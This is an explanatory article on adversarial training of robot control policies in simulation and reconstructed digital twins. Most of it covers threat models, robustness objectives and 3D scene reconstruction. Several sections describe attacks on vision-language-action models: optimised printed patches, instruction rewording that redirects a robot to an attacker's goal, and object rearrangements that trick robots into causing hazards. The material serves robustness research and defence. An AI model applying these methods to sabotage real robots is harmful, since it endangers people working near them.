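# Adversarial Training of Robots in Simulated and Reconstructed Environments

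## What adversarial training of a robot in simulation is

Adversarial training of a robot in simulation is a method for making the program that controls a robot less likely to fail when its surroundings change. Engineers rebuild the robot's surroundings in a simulator, search there for changes that make the program fail, and train it further on the failures they find. A change can be ordinary, such as a lamp in a new place or a part lying on its side, or contrived, such as a printed pattern that makes the program misinterpret the camera image. The method combines adversarial training, which began with image classifiers, with using simulators in place of hardware.

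### The policy and its feedback loop

A robot's control program, called a policy, turns what the robot senses into its next action. In *HyperSim* (Dong, Luo and colleagues, 2026), for example, a real Galaxea R1 humanoid robot had to move an object, such as a red plug, from a deep central bin into one of two neighbouring bins. Colour cameras on the robot's head and wrist delivered ten images a second. Picking from a deep bin is harder than picking from a flat table because the gripper can hit the walls, especially when the object rests against one.

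Many current policies are vision-language-action models (VLAs), large neural networks that take camera images and a written instruction and output robot actions. *Eva-VLA* (Liu, Ruan and colleagues, 2025) represents such a model as a function F: V × L → A, which maps images V and instructions L to actions A. For a typical arm, an action consists of seven numbers. Three give how far the gripper should move along each axis, three give its rotation, and the last opens or closes it.

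The policy runs in a closed loop, so each action changes what the cameras record next. Suppose a reflection in the bin leads the policy to put the gripper two centimetres to the left of the part. The wrist camera now shows the part from an angle that may be rare in the training data, so the next action is less reliable, and a few steps later the gripper may be against the wall. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) list this build-up of small errors among the recurring risks of robots that act on learned models in *Security of World-Model-Based Embodied AI*. The policy can also use new images to correct its mistakes. Evaluating an attack on a robot therefore requires looking at the whole rollout, which is one complete attempt at the task, and not at a single wrong action.

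### The min-max objective

The usual formula comes from Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, who wrote it for image classifiers:

$$\min_{\theta}\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\big[\,W(x,y;\theta)\,\big],\qquad W(x,y;\theta)=\max_{\delta\in\mathcal{S}}\,L(x+\delta,\,y;\,\theta)$$

Here x is an input and y is its correct label. These pairs come from the distribution 𝒟, and 𝔼 is the average over it. δ is a change to the input, and 𝒮 is the set of changes the adversary may make. For images, Mądry and colleagues let each pixel value shift by at most a small fixed amount. θ is the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. L is the loss, which grows as the model's output gets worse, and W is the loss under the worst permitted change. The inner maximum is the attack, which finds the permitted change that raises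 the current model's loss the most. Training is the outer minimum, which finds the parameters that make this worst loss as small as possible on average.

For the bin task, x is a starting scene containing the part, bins, lamps and cameras, and y is the condition that the part ends up in the right bin. δ might turn the part, dim a lamp or shift a camera, so x + δ means the changed scene rather than a literal sum. The simplest loss is 1 for a failed rollout and 0 for a successful one, so its average is the failure rate. That loss gives a search little guidance until the policy fails. Measuring how far the robot's actions deviate from those it takes in the undisturbed scene gives more guidance but can mislead, because different motions can complete the same task. *Eva-VLA*, by Liu and colleagues, combines the two by giving the search a small reward for each deviation and a large bonus when the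 task fails.

Mądry and colleagues point out that a small inner maximum guarantees that no permitted attack succeeds, because even the worst change in 𝒮 does little harm. The guarantee covers only changes in 𝒮, so a policy trained against moved lamps may still fail when the part is upside down. It also depends on the true maximum, which a search may miss. For image classifiers, Mądry and colleagues started gradient searches from 100,000 random points around an image and found that they ended at very similar loss values, which suggested that much worse changes were at least hard to find. This finding does not necessarily hold for robots, whose rollouts involve contact, collisions and long chains of decisions. The failure rate found by a search is therefore best read as a lower bound on the true worst case.

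Adversarial training was first used on image classifiers and later on moving agents. Under their strongest attacks, one network trained by Mądry and colleagues still classified more than 89% of handwritten digits correctly, and another classified 46% of small colour photographs correctly. *Safety of Embodied Navigation* (Wang, Hu and Mu, 2025) describes how attackers moved in those years from altering pixels to using printed patches and doctored stop signs. Liu, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *Spatiotemporal Attacks for Embodied Agents*, then made the first attacks on agents that move through simulated homes and answer questions about them. They altered the surface textures of furniture and other objects, and one agent's accuracy when starting ten steps from its target fell from 50.23% to 6.17%. In a test of 110 questions, retraining on altered scenes raised accuracy under new attacks from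 5.67% to 23.56%, while retraining on random noise raised it only to 8.49%. Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Reinforced Instruction Attacker for Robust Vision-Language Navigation*, trained an attacker to swap key words in a navigation agent's instructions, and trained the agent against it.

### Random, searched and learned difficulty

Domain randomization is the closest relative of adversarial training. It trains a model on randomly varied simulations without searching for the bad cases. Tobin, Fong and colleagues (2017), in *Domain Randomization for Transferring Deep Neural Networks*, drew textures, lights, object positions and camera placements at random, and the resulting detector located real objects to within about 1.5 cm on average. Their hope was that, with enough variety, the real world would look to the model like one more variation. *Unsupervised Feature Learning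 for Manipulation with Contrastive Domain Randomization* (2021) treats the method as minimising an average loss, which in the notation above is

$$\min_{\theta}\;\mathbb{E}_{x,e,y}\big[\,L(o(x,e),\,y;\,\theta)\,\big]$$

where x is now only what matters for the task, such as the position of the part, and e is what should not matter, such as its texture. The image o(x,e) depends on both, y is the right answer, and L and θ mean the same as before.

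Here an average over e replaces the maximum over δ, and the two can differ widely. A policy that fails at two out of a hundred equally likely lamp positions has an average failure rate of 2%, but an adversary who can choose the lamp position can make it fail every time. Training on the average gives those two positions little weight, while training on the maximum concentrates on them but risks wasting effort on scenes the robot will never encounter.

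Researchers use the word "adversarial" for both kinds of training. Dong and colleagues call their training data adversarial, but they generate it with random disturbances. When the simulated gripper comes close to the part, their program moves the part 2 to 20 cm along each axis of the plane and turns it to a random angle. It draws both values uniformly, without regard to what the policy does badly, so under the two formulas this is domain randomization applied mid-task. The disturbances still helped. When a person moved the object during real trials, the policy trained with them succeeded at the first attempt in 60% of trials, against 25% for the policy trained without them. The comparison used 20 starting positions and measured recovery from ordinary bumps rather than resistance to an opponent.

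The worst case that a search finds depends on the policy under attack. In *Eva-VLA*, Liu and colleagues tried changes in simulation, kept the most harmful ones and sampled new ones near them. They compared the results with those from changes drawn uniformly at random from the same ranges. The failure rates below are for π0.5, a recent VLA that failed in 4% of undisturbed rollouts.

| Change to the scene | Random draws | After search |
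|---|---|---|
| Rotation of objects | 35% | 86% |
| Lighting | 5% | 12% |
| Position of a printed image on the table | 12% | 46% |

The dangerous regions can be narrow. On one set of tasks, the policy failed in 98% of rollouts when object rotations were drawn from the region that the search had found. When Liu and colleagues widened that region tenfold, the failure rate fell to 18%, the same as for random draws. Random testing would have made this policy look far more reliable. The rotation figures need some caution, though, because the search could turn objects to any orientation, including knocked over, and part of the 86% may reflect tasks that had become harder for any policy.

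Unlike a single search, a learned opponent improves with experience. *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (Pinto, Davidson and colleagues, 2017) introduced a method in which a second network learns to push the robot off balance while the robot's network learns to withstand the pushes. *Structuring Robotic Harnesses Through Adversarial and Collaborative Play* (Yoo, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses a large pretrained model as the opponent. The policy is computer code rather than a neural network, so the opponent can read it, look for a weak line and propose a scene to exploit it. The opponent's parameters stay fixed, and it learns only from the scores of its earlier proposals. A proposal scores only if the policy fails at first and later improves, so impossible scenes score nothing. The min-max formula does not penalize impossible scenes, so if 𝒮 contains a scene in which the part is out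 of reach, that scene is the maximum.

### The cycle in five steps

A full programme for the bin task runs as follows.

1. **Rebuild the scene.** Engineers measure the real workplace and build a digital twin, a simulated copy of that particular place. One common technique is 3D Gaussian splatting, which rebuilds a scene from photographs as many small coloured blobs.
2. **Attack.** A search looks for permitted changes to the twin that make the current policy drop the part, miss it or hit the bin.
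3. **Retrain.** Engineers train the policy on the failures, usually mixed with ordinary scenes so that it does not lose its clean performance, the success rate when nothing has changed.
4. **Repeat.** They attack the retrained policy anew, since it may resist the old attacks and still fall to fresh ones.
5. **Test on the real robot.** Trials on hardware show whether the gain survives outside the simulator.

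The attack step is the inner maximum of the formula, retraining is the outer minimum, and repeating the steps alternates between them. Rebuilding the scene and testing on hardware are not part of the formula. They determine whether 𝒟 and 𝒮 resemble the place where the robot will work, which matters because optimisation cannot make up for an inaccurate twin.

Published projects tend to cover parts of the cycle. Dong and colleagues scan a real environment and finish on a real robot, but use random disturbances in place of the search. *Eva-VLA* searches and retrains in ready-made simulated scenes. Yoo and colleagues also use ready-made scenes, where they attack and revise repeatedly before moving to a real arm. On the arm, their policies succeeded in 92.5% of trials on four new tasks, a result that measures transfer to new tasks more than resistance to attack.

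### Why the search runs in a simulator

The first reason to use simulation is that physical trials are slow. The search in *Eva-VLA* tries ten candidate changes in each of 50 rounds, or 500 in all. At one minute per attempt, a real arm would need more than eight hours for a single search, not counting the time to put the part back in the bin after each attempt. Training can require far more attempts. Tobin and colleagues note that reinforcement learning, in which a policy improves by trial and error, often takes hundreds of thousands or millions of samples, which could mean thousands of hours on a physical robot.

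Safety is the second reason, because a successful attack makes the robot do the wrong thing. On hardware, that can mean driving a gripper into a bin wall. Dong and colleagues say they tested only one set of tasks on one robot because deep bins carry a risk of collision and physical trials are expensive.

A simulator can also return to exactly the same state, whereas on a real table a part never lands in quite the same place twice. If a policy succeeds in simulation with the lamp on the left and fails with it on the right, the engineer knows that nothing else has changed. *Beyond Single-Axis Testing* (2026) relies on this to compare six policies. It fixes every pairing of starting state and perturbation before the first rollout and tests all six policies on the same set.

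The drawback of training in simulation is the sim-to-real gap, the difference between how a policy behaves in simulation and on the real robot. This gap can be small. *SimFoundry* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.911 between simulated and real performance over seven manipulation tasks and five policy designs. But simulator errors matter more in an attack than in an ordinary test, because an attack searches for any conditions that produce failure, including flaws in the simulated friction or lighting as well as flaws in the policy. A high overall correlation does not show that each failure found this way would also happen on the real robot.

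### The LIBERO benchmark

Much of the evidence on attacks and retraining comes from LIBERO, a set of simulated manipulation tasks by Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *LIBERO*. They designed it to study how a robot learns one task after another without forgetting, not to measure robustness. The original has 130 tasks. Robustness studies mostly use four suites of ten:

- LIBERO-Spatial: the robot always puts a bowl on a plate, but has to choose between two identical bowls by their location.
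- LIBERO-Object: each task involves picking up and placing a different object.
- LIBERO-Goal: the objects and their layout stay the same while the goal changes.
- LIBERO-Long: ten longer tasks, taken from a larger suite of 100.

Each task comes with 50 demonstrations that people recorded by steering the simulated arm. In the usual test, a policy attempts each task 50 times, for a total of 500 rollouts per suite. If the rollouts are independent, the standard error for a policy that succeeds 95% of the time is about one percentage point, so a difference of a point or two between policies could easily be due to chance. LIBERO's scenes come from a program that generates tasks, not from measurements of a real room, so results on it are evidence about the attacking and retraining steps but don't show how well either would work in a reconstructed scene.

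Clean scores on LIBERO are now high, but they are a poor measure of robustness. *LIBERO-MOR* (2026) tested seven VLAs and found clean success rates of 79% to 97%, which dropped to between 40% and 63% under perturbation. On average, the policies kept 48% of their clean success when the robot's actions were delayed and 78% when a distracting object was added. Perturbation also changed the policies' ranking. AVA-VLA scored 95% to CogACT's 94% on clean scenes, but 50% to CogACT's 58% under perturbation.

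## Deciding what the adversary may change

A robustness score depends on which perturbations the tester chose, as the changed ranking on *LIBERO-MOR* showed. A threat model records that choice by specifying what the adversary knows, what it may change and by how much, and what counts as failure. In the min-max formula, it fixes the set 𝒮 of permitted changes and the loss L before the search begins. If 𝒮 is too small, the training has gaps, and if 𝒮 is too large, it includes scenes that no policy could handle.

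### The threat-model checklist

A threat model for a robot answers six questions:

1. What may change? The candidates are surface appearance, lighting, the pose or shape of objects, the camera view, physical pushes, faults in sensors or motors, and the instruction.
2. By how much? Limits in centimetres, degrees or milliseconds let someone check them at the real workplace.
3. When? An attacker may have to fix the change before the rollout, or may be able to react while the robot moves.
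4. What does the adversary know about the policy and the coming rollout?
5. What counts as failure?
6. Is the task still possible after the change?

Image classifier research usually limits how much an adversary may change pixel values, but for robots this is a weak substitute for physical limits. In *Security of Foundation-Model-Powered Embodied Agents*, Liu, Guo and colleagues (2026) call the size of a pixel change a poor proxy for risk, because errors can build up in the closed loop.

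The same survey classifies attackers by access. A white-box attacker can use the policy's weights and gradients. A black-box attacker can only supply inputs or move objects and observe the outputs. A gray-box attacker has partial knowledge, such as the network's architecture, and a system-level attacker may also reach network links or passwords. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2026) gives a short but complete definition of an attacker. The attacker may place one small patch in the robot's view but may not touch the model, its training data, the robot's state or the instruction. The attacker's goal is to steer the robot towards a chosen action, using either gradients or only the predicted actions.

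Failure should be defined with the same care. *Trajectory-Level Redirection Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) lets the adversary change only the wording of the instruction. If the task is to put a bowl on the stove, the attack succeeds only if the bowl ends up on the plate, the original goal is unmet, and the altered instruction still reads as a request to put the bowl on the stove. This is much stricter than counting every wrong movement. A looser definition also counts delay, which matters for an arm that has to keep pace with a production line.

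### Attackers and accidents

A patch and a reflection can each hide an obstacle and cause the same collision. Liu, Guo and colleagues class the patch as a security problem, because someone intended it, and the reflection as a safety problem. Security and safety problems call for different limits on what the adversary may change.

Access, cost and the need to avoid notice limit what a deliberate attacker can change, and the probability of the change occurring by chance is irrelevant. An optimised pattern would never appear on a bin wall by chance, but anyone with a printer can put one there. In their survey of attacks on navigation, Wang and colleagues also list laser spots and electromagnetic signals that corrupt the camera image. Whether these belong in the threat model depends on who can get near the robot with the equipment.

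The limits for natural conditions come from records of the workplace, and frequency matters a great deal. If an arm makes 5,000 picks a day, a condition that arises once in 10,000 picks will occur about every two days. Natural changes can be conspicuous, so a lamp may fail completely. But they are not selected to exploit the policy's weaknesses, such as the lamp position it handles worst, so the worst combination of ten rare conditions may never occur in the robot's lifetime.

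### Worst cases and likely cases

Training on the worst case and training on the average are the two ends of a scale. A measure called conditional value at risk lies between them. It averages the loss over only the worst fraction α of conditions:

$$\min_{\theta}\;\mathbb{E}_{\delta}\big[\,L(x+\delta,\,y;\,\theta)\;\big|\;L\text{ is among the worst fraction }\alpha\,\big]$$

With α = 1, this is the average that domain randomization minimises. As α approaches zero, it approaches the maximum. The policy that fails at two of a hundred lamp positions has a failure rate of 20% over the worst tenth of positions, compared with 2% on average and 100% in the worst case. He and Xu (2026), in *What Transfers in Robot Learning?*, note that the EPOpt method uses this measure over a set of simulators, and that robust adversarial reinforcement learning replaces the set with a learned opponent. They regard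 both as domain randomization that optimises the bad tail instead of the mean.

The argument for training on the tail of the distribution is that random draws rarely hit the conditions that break a policy. *Keep on Going* (2025) compared humanoid movement policies trained against a learned attacker with policies trained on random disturbances, using the same range of perturbations and the same limits for both. The policies trained against the attacker were more robust. Because the limits matched, the gain came from choosing disturbances well, not from allowing larger ones.

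The argument for limiting the adversary to likely conditions is that training for unlikely ones can make a policy too cautious. According to the textbook *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026), a policy trained across widely different dynamics may favour actions that are safe under all of them, which makes it conservative even on the normal robot. Implausible combinations of settings can also teach it to ignore differences that matter. A bin-picking policy trained to handle almost frictionless parts might grip every part hard and move slowly. Kim and Sreenath (2026), in *Robust Adversarial Policy Optimization Under Dynamics Uncertainty*, also name over-conservatism as a risk of approximate adversaries. Their method samples harsher simulated conditions more often but keeps its worst-case rollouts within a set distance of the normal dynamics.

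*RobustRLlib* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2026) compared 17 robust learning methods with standard ones over 273 perturbation settings. The robust methods did better on average, but both groups did much worse as the perturbations grew. The kind of change a method was designed for did not reliably predict where it did well, so an engineer cannot choose a method on that basis without testing it.

He and Xu conclude that conservatism helps when the target conditions are unknown and failure would be serious, and otherwise reduces performance needlessly. This is a reason to divide a single robot's threat model. Training should use a worst-case objective for deliberate attacks and anything that could injure a person, and an average or mildly tail-weighted objective for ordinary variation in lamps and parts.

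### The task must remain possible

Suppose the adversary may cover the part in the bin with a steel plate too heavy for the arm to lift. Every policy then fails. The loss is 1 for all parameters θ, so its gradient is zero and can't be used to improve the policy. There is also no successful demonstration to copy. Once a worst-case search finds this scene, it can't increase the loss by moving to scenes the policy could learn from. A loss with partial credit can make matters worse by rewarding the arm for pushing against the plate.

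A task can also become impossible because information is missing. If an attacker changes "red plug" to "blue plug" in the instruction, no policy can infer that the operator wanted the red one. *Trajectory-Level Redirection Attacks* excludes such cases by requiring that the text still read as the original task. If a cloth covers both cameras, the robot has almost no chance of picking up the object, but the designer can make the test meaningful by counting a safe stop as success.

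The most direct way to check that a changed task is still solvable is to complete it once, using either a scripted planner that knows every position exactly or a person steering the arm. One success proves that the arm can do the task, but not that the cameras show enough to do it. A failure is only weak evidence that the task is impossible, since the planner may be poor. Automatic filters can remove other unsolvable scenes during training.

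Liu, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *EnvTrap*, show how much harm an attacker can do under tight restrictions. Their attacker may only rearrange objects already in the scene and has no access to the model. A robot told to clear a desk may find that the item it should remove now supports a heavy object, which falls when the robot takes the item away. The rearrangement must keep the same objects, the same meaning of the instruction and a feasible task. Each layout then has to pass three checks:

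- The scene stays stable for 30 simulated seconds if the robot does nothing.
- The usual action causes harm in the trap layout but completes the task safely in the original layout and in a harmless rearrangement.
- Five volunteers all judge the layout plausible.

Seven models caused a hazard in 79% to 93% of trap scenes, compared with 0% to 1.4% of harmless rearrangements. The low rate on harmless rearrangements shows that the models were not simply confused by an unfamiliar layout. The three checks do not require anyone to complete the task safely in the trap layout, so a team that wants to train on such scenes should add that requirement.

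### A patch designed from the first frames

Many patch attacks assume that the attacker has seen the whole rollout in advance. *Partially Observable Adversarial Patch Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) removes that assumption. The attacker sees only the first K camera frames, along with the robot's states and actions, and must then choose one patch that stays fixed for the rest of the rollout. The attacker cannot command the robot or alter its controller, but does have broad gray-box access to the model. The attack uses the model's attention maps, which show which image regions it links to which words, and optimises the patch by gradient.

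The attack first places the patch where the model pays the most attention in the last observed frame. It then changes the patch's pattern to both move the model's attention away from the objects named in the instruction and make the arm's path less smooth.

On the four LIBERO suites, OpenVLA's average failure rate was 58.7% when the attacker saw 10 frames and 81.0% when the attacker saw 30. These rates count every failed rollout, including any that would have failed without a patch. With 30 frames, making a patch took about 50 seconds, compared with 351 to 783 seconds for a method that optimised over the full rollout. Compressing or blurring the images before they reached the policy barely helped, with failure rates of 79.2% and 80.2% respectively.

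Wang and colleagues then printed an 18 × 18 cm patch and mounted it in the workspace of a real arm, facing the overhead camera. They ran 50 trials in each condition.

| Real task | Success without patch | Success with patch |
|---|---|---|
| Put a ranch bottle into a pot | 72% | 12% |
| Move a toy tiger from one bowl to another | 58% | 8% |

The drops are far too large to be chance. But the physical test did not use a plain board or random pattern of the same size as a control, so it does not show how much of the drop came from the optimised pattern and how much from a large new object in view. The fixed overhead camera also favoured the attacker, since the patch always faced it. For a threat model, the result means that keeping most of a rollout secret offers little protection against an attacker who has a copy of the policy.

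### Patches in scanned buildings

A moving robot sees a patch from many angles, which makes an attack harder. Chen, Tu and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Physically Realizable Adversarial Attacks in Embodied Vision Navigation*, tested this in HM3D, a collection of 3D scans of real buildings. A simulated agent had to find an object, such as a television, using a neural network that detects objects in its camera images. The attacker had white-box access to the detector and could stick a partly transparent patch on the object, but could not alter the model or the camera. Applying a patch is easier than replacing the object's entire surface texture.

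To make the patch work from many angles, Chen and colleagues rendered the object from cameras placed in circles around it and kept the views in which the detector found it. They adjusted the patch's colours to increase the detector's error over those views, then adjusted its transparency. Average navigation success fell from 94.85% to 72.46%. Success fell from 100% to 60% for the television but did not change for the bed.

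These figures are rough. The test used one scene per type of object. The paper describes 100 episodes, but percentages such as 93.75% for the plant cannot come from 100 attempts and fit groups of about 16. There was no physical test.

The television results also show why the definition of failure matters. With the patch, the detector missed the television in 98% of test views, up from 19% without the patch, yet the agent still reached the television in 60% of episodes. A threat model that counted missed detections as failures would have greatly overstated the damage. Two likely reasons for the gap are that a moving agent gets many chances to see its target, and that the patch was made with one renderer but the navigation test used another, which cannot display transparent materials properly.

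### Systematic fault injection

Adversaries that only add patches or rearrange objects don't test for faults such as a gripper opening too early. *EAST* (Tian, Li and colleagues, 2026) defines eight faults for simulated two-armed robots. The faults hide the target in the image, delete it from the instruction, swap the roles of two objects in the instruction, shift an object, change its friction, override a gripper command, delay one arm, or alter the timing of a handover between arms. The tests covered six tasks and two policies in RoboTwin, a digital-twin simulator, and did not include a physical robot.

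Before a run, the program checks that the fault applies to the task, that the simulator can execute it and that the task still makes sense. Shifting an object, for instance, must leave the scene stable and the robot able to act in it. When Tian and colleagues removed the check on fault settings, the share of candidates that gave valid tests fell from 81.0% to 60.6%. After a run, the program checks that the fault occurred. It then distinguishes between ordinary task failures, breaches of a safety rule, and runs in which the policy either never met the intended hazard or handled it safely.

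In the main comparison, 515 of 600 attempts were valid tests, and 182 of those broke a safety rule. In 82 of these unsafe runs, the robot also completed its task, so measuring only the success rate would have missed 45% of them. In one such run, the altered instruction told the robot to place the plate on the container. The robot released the container in the wrong place, then later passed the original test by getting the container onto the plate, without doing what the altered instruction asked.

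*EAST* enumerates faults in a fixed list of tests and does not use earlier results to search for the worst ones. In all five repetitions, it targeted each of the 74 possible combinations of task, policy and fault, and obtained valid tests for 63. Random choice among permitted faults targeted only 59 to 63 combinations but uncovered 39 distinct kinds of safety failure, compared with 27 for *EAST*. Systematic coverage is therefore useful for showing what a team has tested, but it does not replace a search for the worst faults.

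The handover fault illustrates the solvability problem. In a separate check, it led to a safety violation in all 200 runs, for both policies. If the fault forces one arm to let go before the other has a grip, the object falls whatever the policy does. Such a test can justify a mechanical interlock, but retraining on it is unlikely to help.

### A threat model for the bin-picking arm

The table applies the checklist to the bin task with the red plug. The numbers are illustrative, and a real team would replace them with measurements from its own site. The attacker is a visitor who can leave something near the robot before a shift but cannot reach into the cell while the robot is running.

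| Entry | Rare natural conditions | Deliberate attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Surface appearance | Dust, scratches and labels found on site | One printed patch, up to 18 × 18 cm, on the table or a bin wall |
| Lighting | Any one lamp off; brightness 50% to 150% of normal | No change |
| Object pose | Any stable position in the bin, including against a wall | Same range, at the attacker's choice |
| Object shape | Measured manufacturing variation | No change |
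| Camera view | Head camera up to 1 cm and 2° out of place | No change |
| Pushes | One bump that moves the plug up to 20 cm within the bin | None |
| Faults | Commands up to 200 ms late, or two camera images | None |
| Instruction | Operators' own wordings for the same plug and bin | No change |
| Timing | Before or during the rollout | Before the rollout only |
| Knowledge | None | White-box, with a new attack after each retraining |
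| Failure | Plug not in the right bin within 60 seconds, plug dropped outside, or gripper hits a wall | Same, with delivery to the attacker's chosen bin recorded separately |
| Solvability check | A planner or a person completes the task from each type of scene | Same, with the patch in place |
| Training objective | Average over the worst 10% of conditions | Worst change the search can find |

White-box access is a realistic assumption for a policy built on openly published weights, though a pessimistic one for a private policy. The patch must not cover the plug or block the cameras' view of it, because the policy could then fail for lack of information rather than because of the attack. The threat model excludes lasers and projectors, so a good result under it would not be evidence of resistance to them.

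## Rebuilding a real scene as a simulator, and checking it

The attack search needs a simulator in which it can make the changes that the threat model allows. A digital twin provides this by combining two models of the same workplace, one that produces the images the robot's cameras would record and one that calculates how objects move when the gripper touches them. Recent systems mostly use 3D Gaussian splatting for the images and a conventional physics engine for the motion. The two models must stay aligned. If the plug appears in one place in the images but its solid shape is somewhere else in the physics engine, the policy will fail for reasons unrelated to its training.

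### Filming the scene and locating the camera

In *POLARIS*, Jain, Zhang and colleagues first film the scene with a single camera for two to five minutes. They record the fixed background and the robot in separate videos, and the whole capture takes five to ten minutes. In a bin-picking cell, the bins should be empty for the background video, because anything left in them becomes part of the fixed background.

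The next step is to work out where the camera was for each frame. Structure-from-motion software finds the same physical points, such as the corner of a bin, in many frames, then solves for the camera and point positions that best fit all the frames. The solution has no scale, because a room twice as large, filmed from twice as far away, gives the same images. Jain and colleagues fix the scale with a printed calibration board of known size, and the GSWorld simulator uses markers for the same purpose. A scale error of 2% displaces a part half a metre from the robot by one centimetre, which can be enough to make the robot miss a small plug.

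Small errors in the camera positions also blur the result. *SimFoundry*, which builds a twin from one video, lets the fitting program shift and turn each camera slightly. This affected sharpness more than any other design choice. Without it, the images stayed blurry regardless of the resolution or number of frames.

### Fitting the Gaussians

Kerbl and colleagues introduced 3D Gaussian splatting in 2023. It represents a scene as many soft-edged blobs, each with a centre μ, a shape Σ, an opacity o and a colour c. The density of a blob at a point x in space is

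$$G(x)=\exp\!\Big(-\tfrac12\,(x-\mu)^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}(x-\mu)\Big),\qquad \Sigma=R\,S\,S^{\top}R^{\top}$$

S holds the blob's widths along its three axes, and R is its rotation. The density is 1 at the centre and falls off in every direction like a bell curve.

To draw an image, the renderer projects each blob onto the image plane, where it becomes a soft ellipse with centre mᵢ and shape Σ′ᵢ. The blob's opacity at a pixel u is

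$$\alpha_i=o_i\,\exp\!\Big(-\tfrac12\,(u-m_i)^{\top}\Sigma_i'^{-1}(u-m_i)\Big)$$

The renderer sorts the blobs from nearest to farthest and blends their colours:

$$C(u)=\sum_i c_i\,w_i,\qquad w_i=\alpha_i\prod_{j<i}(1-\alpha_j)$$

The product is the share of light that passes through all the nearer blobs. This step is called alpha blending.

Suppose three blobs cover a pixel at the edge of the red plug. The offset in the table is the distance from the pixel to each blob's centre, in standard deviations of the ellipse.

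| Blob | Distance | Opacity o | Offset | α | Light not yet blocked | Weight w |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red plug | 0.60 m | 0.80 | 1.0 | 0.485 | 1.000 | 0.485 |
| Grey bin wall | 0.70 m | 0.90 | 0.5 | 0.794 | 0.515 | 0.409 |
| Dark table | 0.80 m | 0.95 | 0.0 | 0.950 | 0.106 | 0.101 |

For the plug, α = 0.80 × exp(−0.5) = 0.485. That leaves 0.515 of the light for the wall, which contributes 0.794 of that, or 0.409 of the total. If the red, green and blue values are (0.9, 0.1, 0.1) for the plug, (0.5, 0.5, 0.5) for the wall and (0.2, 0.2, 0.2) for the table, the pixel's red value is 0.485 × 0.9 + 0.409 × 0.5 + 0.101 × 0.2 = 0.66. The green and blue values are both 0.27, so the pixel is a dull red.

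During fitting, the program runs this calculation for every pixel of the training frames and compares the result with the video. Each operation has a gradient, so the program can adjust all the centres, shapes, opacities and colours together to reduce the difference.

### Why good images can hide bad geometry

In the example, the distances affect the pixel's colour only by setting the order of the blobs. If the wall blob moved from 0.70 m to 0.65 m and shrank so that it still covered the same pixels, the colour would not change. Views from other angles would reveal the error on a patterned wall, but on a plain grey wall they give the fitting program little information about the wall's distance. The program may also leave "floaters", stray blobs in mid-air that improve the match to a few frames.

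The physics engine needs solid surfaces. Jain and colleagues obtain them by rendering the distance to the scene from many viewpoints and merging the results in a three-dimensional grid. Each grid point stores its distance to the nearest surface, and a standard algorithm called marching cubes draws a mesh where that distance is zero. The soft edges of the blobs can cause errors. In the worked pixel, the weighted average of the three distances is 0.66 m, which is in the empty space between the plug and the wall. Merging many views removes some of these errors. Jain and colleagues also use flat discs instead of three-dimensional blobs, because discs lie along surfaces and give a more accurate mesh.

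The remaining errors matter for robot tasks. When the *SimFoundry* team rebuilt its own scenes with the PolaRiS tools, the table mesh was slightly uneven, so a marker pen could roll away. The team had to add an invisible flat surface to support the objects.

Gu, Chen and colleagues (2026) give a more serious example in *Real2Worlds2Real*. They trained a policy to insert a gear on a real robot, where it succeeded in 43.3% of trials, and then refined it in several twins. The *SimFoundry* twin had gears without teeth and the wrong spacing between the shafts. The policy refined in that twin succeeded in 40.0% of real trials, compared with 93.3% for the policy refined in Gu and colleagues' own twin. The size of the gap is uncertain because they ran the rival system themselves and used only 30 real trials per figure, but the missing teeth are a clear reason why the corrections would not transfer.

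Image scores can miss such faults. On scenes from three public datasets, Gu and colleagues' system scored 0.85 out of 1 for the structural similarity of its images to the real ones, but only 0.108 for the accuracy and completeness of visible surfaces, with a tolerance of one centimetre. In the same surface test, *SimFoundry* scored 0.002, although its own paper reports 0.81 to 0.92 with the same tolerance. The *SimFoundry* team used 12 tabletop scenes of standard objects, whereas Gu and colleagues used more varied recordings and did not correct for errors in position or scale. A published accuracy figure is therefore a poor guide to a new site, where the engineer has to measure the parts that the robot will touch.

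One remedy is to give the fitting program information about distance. In simplified form, the loss becomes

$$L=\sum_u\big|C(u)-C^{*}(u)\big|+\lambda\sum_u k(u)\,\big|D(u)-D^{*}(u)\big|$$

where C* is the recorded colour, D is the rendered distance, D* is a reference distance, k(u) is zero where the reference is unreliable, and λ sets the weight of the second term. *SimFoundry* takes D* from a neural network that estimates distance from images, which reduces floaters above plain surfaces.

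A laser scanner, or LiDAR, can supply measured distances for the same term, and its points can serve as starting positions for the blobs. These measurements help most on blank surfaces such as bin walls, where photographs give the least information about distance. They are less useful on shiny metal and clear plastic, which return poor laser readings, and on details finer than the scanner can resolve.

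### Separating the objects that move

A splat of the whole cell captures the plug as part of the background, so the image of the plug would stay in place even if the gripper tried to pick it up. Most systems therefore build a hybrid scene, with a splat for the background and a separate model for each object the robot will handle. Simple meshes represent the table and bin walls in the physics engine. Gu and colleagues delete the background blobs around each object's original position, then inspect rendered views for leftover fragments and holes.

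*SimFoundry* separates the objects automatically. It detects an object in the first frame, cuts it out, fills the hole with an image-editing model and repeats until no objects remain. Another model turns each cut-out into a complete 3D mesh, which means guessing the side the camera did not see. *SimFoundry* then places the meshes in a physics engine and lets them settle until none overlap. This makes the scene stable but can move objects away from their measured positions.

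For the background, the user can clear the scene and film it again, or use a video model to erase the objects from the original recording, which takes about 90 minutes on one graphics card. In five test scenes, the erased backgrounds matched the real video better than the refilmed ones on all seven image measures, probably because a program calculated their alignment while a person aligned the refilmed ones by eye. But the video model sometimes added material that floated around the table and hid part of an object. The team used mesh backgrounds for some robot experiments because parts of the splat close to the camera disappeared and rendering was slow.

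### Setting mass, friction and stiffness

An object's motion depends on its physical properties as well as its geometry. A video can reveal friction but often not mass. When a plug slides to a stop on a level table, friction applies a force of μmg, where μ is now the friction coefficient, m is the mass and g is the acceleration due to gravity. Dividing by m gives a deceleration of μg, so a light plug and a heavy one with the same friction coefficient slow down identically.

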